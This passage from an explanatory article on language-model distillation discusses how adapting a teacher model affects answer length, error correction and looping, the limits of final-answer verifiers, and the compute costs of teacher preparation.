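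Jiang and colleagues describe a case in which the teacher discouraged long answers, although teachers are usually associated with them. Llama-3.2-1B's answers to simple word problems grew longer when the verifier's gradient overwhelmed the teacher's, and they say that restoring the teacher's influence suppressed the growth. A verifier that checks only the final number doesn't penalise a model for repeatedly checking the same multiplication, but a teacher that has been shown a concise solution does. The final training reward was 0.072 in the failed run and 0.822 with M3-Soft.

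This is a stylised illustration, not a controlled test of length. The failed run used reinforcement learning alone, so it shows what can happen without a teacher, not what happens when a teacher is present but outweighed. The example still illustrates that a teacher's effect on length depends on which continuations it assigns high probability. A teacher with a short solution in its prompt may assign a higher probability to stopping where a long-reasoning teacher would assign a higher probability to another check.

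### What a correct ending leaves unchecked

Adapting the teacher could help where it would otherwise continue from a student's mistake. In the earlier example, after the student had written 7 × 8 = 54, writing "Wait" to go back and check had a reward of −1.6 because the teacher gave that word a probability of only 0.01. If adaptation raised the probability to 0.40, the reward would become +2.1.

But the verifier checks only the final answer, so it has the same limitation as the completion test. If the teacher continues the error for 200 tokens before fixing it, the update reinforces all 200. The teacher also may not learn to penalise the original error. If it recovers reliably, the error hardly lowers its chance of success, so training with the verifier does little to discourage it. Zhang and colleagues themselves caution that better completions don't establish better token-level scores.

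Loops show the same gap. If a teacher repeats each token of a loop with probability 0.99, it will almost certainly leave the loop within the 9,216 tokens that SPTA allows for a continuation. All eight continuations could then reach the right answer, and the verifier would put no pressure on the teacher to leave sooner. At a probability of 0.9999, about 40% of continuations would still be looping at the limit, and training would penalise them. Adaptation should therefore work better against a teacher's most persistent loops than against milder ones that can still do damage during distillation. The openings also come from the student before distillation, when loops are often rare, so the teacher may get little practice with them.

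Collecting new openings during training would address this but take more computation. A second round of SPTA raised the Qwen3-4B-Base student from 35.30% to 36.57%, though both models also received more training. Even in one round, the teacher writes eight continuations per problem in each of five passes over the data, while the student writes four answers per problem in a single pass. If both stages use every problem, preparing the teacher takes ten times as many generated texts as the distillation. Developers may be able to use one prepared teacher for several students. Ma and colleagues reused a teacher prepared for Qwen3-1.7B with a 0.6-billion-parameter student, which scored 30.80%, compared with 29.64% with the ordinary reinforcement-trained teacher.

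All these methods need answers that software can check, which mostly limits them to mathematics and code, but teachers can also be unreliable in other subjects. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, ULab UIUC found that a Qwen3-14B teacher's accuracy fell from 62.1% to 46.0% when it had to continue a student's text. Those questions are multiple-choice and have an answer key, but essays and open-ended conversations don't. Even in mathematics, nobody has tested an adapted teacher on the selected hard problems where Yang and colleagues found that distillation lowered accuracy. Those problems may need a better teacher most, but they also provide the fewest correct continuations for training it.
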